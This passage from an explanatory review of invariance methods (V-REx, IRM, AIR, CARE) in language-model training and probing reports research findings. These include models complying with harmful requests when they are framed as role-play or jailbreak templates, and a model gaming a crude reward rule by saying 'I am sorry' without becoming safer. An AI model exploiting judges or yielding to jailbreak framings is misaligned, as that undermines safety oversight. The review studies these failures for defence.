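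Comparisons should also control for pretraining. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) criticises the standard protocol for not addressing pretrained weights. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, find it unclear whether recent gains come from better methods. All methods should therefore start from the same network, preferably one whose pretraining did not include the test conditions. They should also be tested on more than one dataset, because Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark often do poorly on another. They advise developers to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

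Estimating how often large changes occur requires data from deployed systems. Hospitals, for instance, could record how strongly each suspected feature predicts the diagnosis, then measure it again at new sites and in later years. Researchers could compare the recorded changes with the size of change at which a robust model starts to outperform ERM.

In the text example, that point is reached when 62.5% of cases fit the training pattern. If each deployment either keeps the training mix or fully reverses it, the model that ignores the source has higher average accuracy only when more than 29% of deployments reverse the mix. A developer who needs at least 70% accuracy in every deployment would prefer that model even if only one deployment reversed the mix.

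## Whether the objectives help language models

For a language model, an environment is usually a way of presenting a task, such as a prompt style, a framing, a data source or a persona. For example, a model may refuse a harmful request stated plainly but comply when the same request is part of a role-play. Developers can vary the presentation while keeping the task the same, which is rarely possible when the environments are hospitals or wildlife cameras. But the environments can still differ in difficulty and in how reliable the scoring is, and V-REx penalises both differences as if they were instability.

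### V-REx in reinforcement learning

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, wanted a model to act on the intent behind a request, whatever its wording. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B, an open-weight model, on groups of prompts that express the same task in different ways. Some prompts in each group, called anchors, have answers that a simple rule can check, such as multiple-choice questions. The rest are open-ended. The tasks cover three areas:

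- safety, with harmful requests whose open-ended versions use common jailbreak templates
- moral reasoning, with both clear-cut cases and dilemmas
- school mathematics

For open-ended safety and moral prompts, a language model scores the responses. The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. The risk in a context is the negative expected reward. To apply V-REx, Wang and colleagues added λ times the variance of the risks across contexts to the average risk. They repeated the experiment with GSPO, a related algorithm.

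The strictest measure is group accuracy, the share of groups in which the model gets every version right. If a group had ten versions and a model got each one right 85% of the time independently, it would solve about 20% of the groups. GPT-5.2 answered 84.23% of the safety prompts correctly but solved only 18.27% of the groups.

The table gives group accuracy in per cent. Wang and colleagues built the familiar prompts the same way as the training prompts, and used other models and procedures to write the new ones.

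| Training | Safety, familiar | Moral, familiar | Maths, familiar | Safety, new | Moral, new | Maths, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.15 | 34.31 | 64.60 | 13.73 | 14.71 | 40.71 |
| GRPO + V-REx | 35.40 | 7.15 | 60.71 | 8.82 | 3.68 | 42.48 |
| GRPO + AIR | 84.62 | 59.85 | 63.72 | 60.78 | 47.79 | 61.06 |
| GSPO | 70.19 | 40.15 | 65.49 | 16.67 | 19.12 | 54.87 |
| GSPO + V-REx | 33.20 | 10.80 | 58.94 | 12.75 | 11.76 | 45.13 |
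| GSPO + AIR | 98.08 | 65.69 | 68.14 | 63.73 | 49.26 | 51.33 |

On familiar prompts, adding V-REx to GRPO cut group accuracy on safety from 71.15% to 35.40%, but on mathematics only from 64.60% to 60.71%. On new prompts, safety accuracy fell less, because it was already low with GRPO alone, and mathematics accuracy rose slightly.

The V-REx figures for familiar prompts need some caution because they don't correspond to whole numbers of groups in the test sets of 104, 137 and 113 groups (for example, 35.40% of 104 is 36.8), while all the other values in those columns do. The V-REx figures may be averages over several runs, but Wang and colleagues report no variation between runs for any method.

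### Equality at the expense of the reliable context

Wang and colleagues explain the loss by noting that V-REx can equalise risks by making the model worse in the context where it does better. A strong penalty gives the lowest risk a negative weight, as calculated earlier, so training raises that risk. This helps in Colored MNIST, where the lower risk comes from relying on colour. Here the anchors probably have lower risks because they are easier and have cleaner scores, so raising their risk removes a skill rather than a spurious feature. The small loss in mathematics fits this explanation, because a program can check most of the answers, so the contexts differ less in reliability.

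The reward scheme may add to the problem. A safe refusal to an open-ended prompt earns 1.25, or 2.5 if it is also friendly. If the model always refuses safely in two contexts but is friendly more often in one, the two contexts can have different risks, and V-REx would penalise that difference too.

Wang and colleagues do not test their explanation directly. To do so, they would need to report accuracy separately for the anchors and the open-ended prompts, and show that accuracy on the anchors fell.

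Their repair, anchor invariance regularisation (AIR), replaces the variance with

Σ (R_c − R_anchor)², summed over the open-ended contexts c,

and treats R_anchor as a constant when calculating the gradient. The penalty therefore never directly pushes the anchor's risk up, although that risk can still change through the parameters that all contexts share. If the model does worse on an open-ended prompt than on the anchor, AIR adds weight to improving it. If the model earns more reward there than on the anchor, it may be exploiting the judge, and AIR pulls the reward back towards the anchor's level.

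With GRPO, AIR reached 84.62% on familiar safety prompts. It raised average group accuracy on new prompts across the three areas from 23.05% to 56.54%. In another test, Wang and colleagues replaced the judge for open-ended safety prompts with a crude rule that rewarded phrases such as "I am sorry". GRPO alone earned nearly the full reward, but a proper judge did not rate the model as safer. With AIR, the model also satisfied the rule, and the judge did rate its behaviour as safer.

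These results are better evidence for using a trusted reference than for equalizing risks. When the open-ended prompts are the weaker ones, AIR mostly gives them more weight. Group DRO or more training on those prompts might achieve much of the same gain, but Wang and colleagues did not compare AIR with either.

### Was V-REx tuned as carefully?

Wang and colleagues varied the weight λ for AIR, found the best results between 0.0008 and 0.001, and used 0.0008. They report no such search for V-REx and do not give its weight. As λ approaches zero, V-REx becomes ordinary GRPO, so a careful search should have found a setting that did about as well as GRPO. The 36-point loss shows that one setting was harmful, but a weaker penalty might have helped.

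The missing value of λ also matters for explaining the loss. In Wang and colleagues' two-context proof, V-REx pushes the anchor's risk up only if λ is larger than 1 divided by the gap between the risks. The paper's rewards range from −2 to 3.75, so the gap is at most 5.75 and λ must exceed about 0.17, over 200 times the weight used for AIR. GRPO rescales rewards, so the threshold in training may differ. If V-REx's weight was as small as AIR's, the proof would not explain the loss, and if it was above the threshold, a smaller weight might have avoided the harm.

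Other evidence suggests that the weight on such penalties has to be found by search. *RVPO* (2026) penalises variance across reward objectives instead of environments. On medical questions, its results rose and fell irregularly as the penalty weight changed, although some of this may be chance because each weight was run only once.

Group DRO has a better record in reinforcement learning, but with groups based on difficulty. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) sorted reasoning problems by how often the model could currently solve them and gave more weight to groups with high loss. For three sizes of Qwen3 model, the share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts was 9% to 13% higher than with GRPO. The groups change as the model improves, so the gain shows that it helps to concentrate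 on problems the model has not mastered. It does not show that group DRO helps a model cope with a new context.

### Finding concepts inside a model

Researchers can use the same objectives to train small classifiers on a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. One such classifier, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict, for example, whether a prompt is harmful. The weights define a direction that represents the concept, but a direction learned from one kind of prompt often fails on another.

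Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, tested whether V-REx, IRM and group DRO prevent this failure. They used four language models with up to about 7 billion parameters, and three concepts:

- Grammatical number, meaning whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. The environments are simple and complex sentences.
- Harmfulness of a prompt. The environments are direct requests and adversarial ones, which use devices such as role-play.
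- Toxicity of a statement. The environments are the demographic groups that the statements describe.

For the first two concepts, the environment matched the label in 95% of training examples. For instance, 95% of harmful prompts were adversarial and 95% of harmless ones were direct. The tests removed this link or reversed it, so that the original pairing held in only 5% of cases. For toxicity, 65% of the training statements were about LGBTQ people, and the tests shifted that emphasis to each of seven other groups in turn.

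The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the models and layers that Karlekar and colleagues tested. The first column covers grammatical number and harmfulness.

| Probe | Link as in training | Number, link removed | Number, link reversed | Harmfulness, link reversed | Toxicity, other groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.7 | 55.4 | 16.7 | 39.1 | 64.9 |
| V-REx | 93.6 | 56.8 | 20.1 | 40.3 | 63.9 |
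| IRM | 92.9 | 55.5 | 18.2 | 35.9 | 61.6 |
| Group DRO | 92.9 | 53.4 | 14.1 | 38.5 | 62.4 |
| CARE, shared direction | 96.1 | 88.1 | 78.8 | 59.2 | 69.7 |
| CARE, shared and specific | 96.1 | 71.6 | 47.2 | 44.2 | 68.7 |

V-REx beat the ordinary probe by one to three points when the link changed, but it still did much worse than guessing after a reversal. IRM and group DRO did not consistently help.

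As a test of the penalties, this has the same flaw as DeconDTN's. When the labels are equally common, a probe that recognises only the environment is wrong on 5% of training examples in each environment, so neither V-REx nor IRM penalises it. Group DRO had a related problem because its groups were whole environments. If Karlekar and colleagues had combined environment with label, as Sagawa and colleagues did, the rare direct but harmful prompts would have formed their own group.

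Karlekar and colleagues' own method, CARE, splits each concept into a shared direction and a specific direction for each environment, at right angles to the shared one. In training, the prediction for an example with activations h from environment z depends on

w_shared·h + w_z·h + b,

where b is a constant. For a prompt from an unknown environment, the probe can use the shared direction alone. On WildGuard, a separate collection of harmful and harmless prompts, the shared direction reached 79.7%, compared with 66.5% for V-REx and 65.7% for the ordinary probe.

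The specific directions have a narrower use. Adding them raised accuracy on toxicity in one GPT-2 layer from 61.5% to 68.0% when all groups were equally common. But for grammatical number in Ministral-3B, adding them lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 6.1% after the link between environment and label reversed, presumably because they had captured that link. In tests on partly artificial data, swapping the specific directions between environments did great damage when the environments encoded the concept differently, and almost none when they shared one direction.

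A check by Karlekar and colleagues casts doubt on the role of environments in CARE's success. They randomly flipped up to half of the environment labels for grammatical number. With half flipped, the labels carry no information about the true environment. Yet in Ministral-3B, the shared direction's accuracy on the reversed test stayed above 72% however many labels were flipped, compared with 7.2% for the ordinary probe. On this task, most of the improvement must therefore come from something else in the training procedure, perhaps the fixed length that CARE gives its directions.

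CARE can also include a penalty on the shared direction. On validation data with the same link as in training, the V-REx penalty raised the shared direction's accuracy by about 3.5 points, and a penalty based on group DRO raised it by about 5. The IRM penalty lowered it by 13 points. Karlekar and colleagues do not report whether these effects persist when the link changes.

The result for IRM is very different when a cue's link to the label visibly varies between training environments. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on the fixed features of DistilBERT, a small language model, using book reviews, news articles and film plots. In one set of experiments, they inserted words that matched the label in 70% of texts in one training environment, 90% in the other and none in the test set. In two others, the misleading cue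 came from a hidden common cause or from how they selected the texts.

IRM beat ERM by 6.9 to 58.1 points in all nine combinations of cue and dataset, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. Grunenwald and colleagues did not test V-REx. However, a classifier that followed the inserted words would be wrong on 30% of texts in one environment and 10% in the other, and V-REx would easily detect that difference.

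These tests suit IRM well, because the cue reverses completely and the classifier is too simple to memorise much. Naturally occurring environments may be less informative. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study of sentence pairs by Dranker and colleagues. In that study, IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, but did better when the researchers built environments that differed in a known bias.

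### Teaching one problem in four domains

Distillation trains a small model on worked solutions from a larger one. The small model may learn to solve a calculation about money but fail when the same calculation concerns a drug dose. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026) tried to prevent this in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*. They had GPT-4.5 rewrite each problem in four domains (mathematics, medicine, law and science) while keeping its logical structure, then trained LLaMA-2-7B on the solutions.

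The method compares the gradients from the four versions, but it is not the IGA penalty described earlier. For each parameter, it multiplies the average gradient by exp(−τV), where V is the gradient's variance between domains and τ = 0.5. If the gradients agree, the factor is 1 and training proceeds as usual. If V is 2, the factor is 0.37, so the parameter changes more slowly. An extra step fits the result into the small set of parameters being trained.

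The table gives accuracy in per cent on out-of-distribution questions from three reasoning benchmarks.

| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |
| IRM | 69.1 | 64.3 | 72.7 |
| V-REx | 69.8 | 64.9 | 73.1 |
| Four domains, plain average of gradients | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Four domains, full method | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |

V-REx scores three to five points higher than ordinary fine-tuning, but ordinary training on the four-domain data (the fourth row) beats V-REx by more than five points on every benchmark. If V-REx was trained on the same four-domain data, its penalty lowered the scores. Otherwise, the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the data.

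The full method gains about four points over plain averaging, which is the best evidence in this experiment that comparing environments helps. But the data matter more, since moving from one domain to four raised accuracy by about eight points without any comparison of gradients.

The gradient comparison also depends on matching the problems. When Cheng and colleagues compared gradients between unrelated problems, accuracy on ARB fell to 73.6%, below the 75.1% for plain averaging. Gradients then differ because the problems differ, so the method suppresses useful changes. Similarly, in the earlier test with MNIST markers, V-REx did much better when every environment contained the same images.

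In one test on written reasoning, randomness could account for much of an apparent gain. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector to judge whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, using an IRM penalty and a second penalty that makes environments harder to tell apart. The detector scored 0.72 on a measure that rewards stable verdicts when only irrelevant details change, while the best single competitor scored 0.67. However, a combination of four copies of a competing detector, trained with different random seeds, scored 0.71. More than 80% of the instability came from random variation rather than changes in the data. The SIFT detector also gave no verdict on 51% of the cases.

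### Looking for what different framings have in common

Lopez-Paz proposes using invariance when a model answers a question instead of when it trains, but has not tested the idea. The proposal applies the earlier argument for invariance over likelihood to the contexts in which people can ask a question, such as a persona, a discipline or a language:

1. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change the answer.
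2. Have it answer the question from each perspective, with its reasoning.
3. Ask it what the answers have in common, and keep only that. If they share nothing, the model should decline to answer.

For a list of symptoms, the perspectives might be those of a rheumatologist, a haematologist and an endocrinologist. Developers could also train the model on the answers that remain.

A common alternative is to ask the same question several times and take a majority vote. If the wording misleads the model, repeating the question may only confirm the mistake, whereas changing the framing could expose it. The model's written reasoning may also help expose shortcuts, if it is faithful.

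Requiring a model to give the same answer under every framing can withhold many correct answers. Suppose that a model answers correctly under each of five framings 90% of the time, and that its errors are independent. All five answers are correct only 59% of the time, while a majority vote is correct 99% of the time. Lopez-Paz suggests that the model could compare the reasoning behind conflicting answers, which might recover some of the withheld answers, but warns that too many perspectives could leave nothing in common.

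The opposite problem arises when the errors are not independent. A model's personas all come from the same training text, so they may all repeat an error that is common in it. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that exposing such errors requires other models, retrieved documents or experiments. The third step is also vulnerable, because the same model decides what the answers have in common.

Unlike V-REx and IRM, the procedure has no labels to calculate risk from, so it can measure agreement but not accuracy. A useful experiment would compare it with a majority vote over the same framings, using the same number of responses. The test questions would have known answers and some framings that reliably lead the model to wrong answers.
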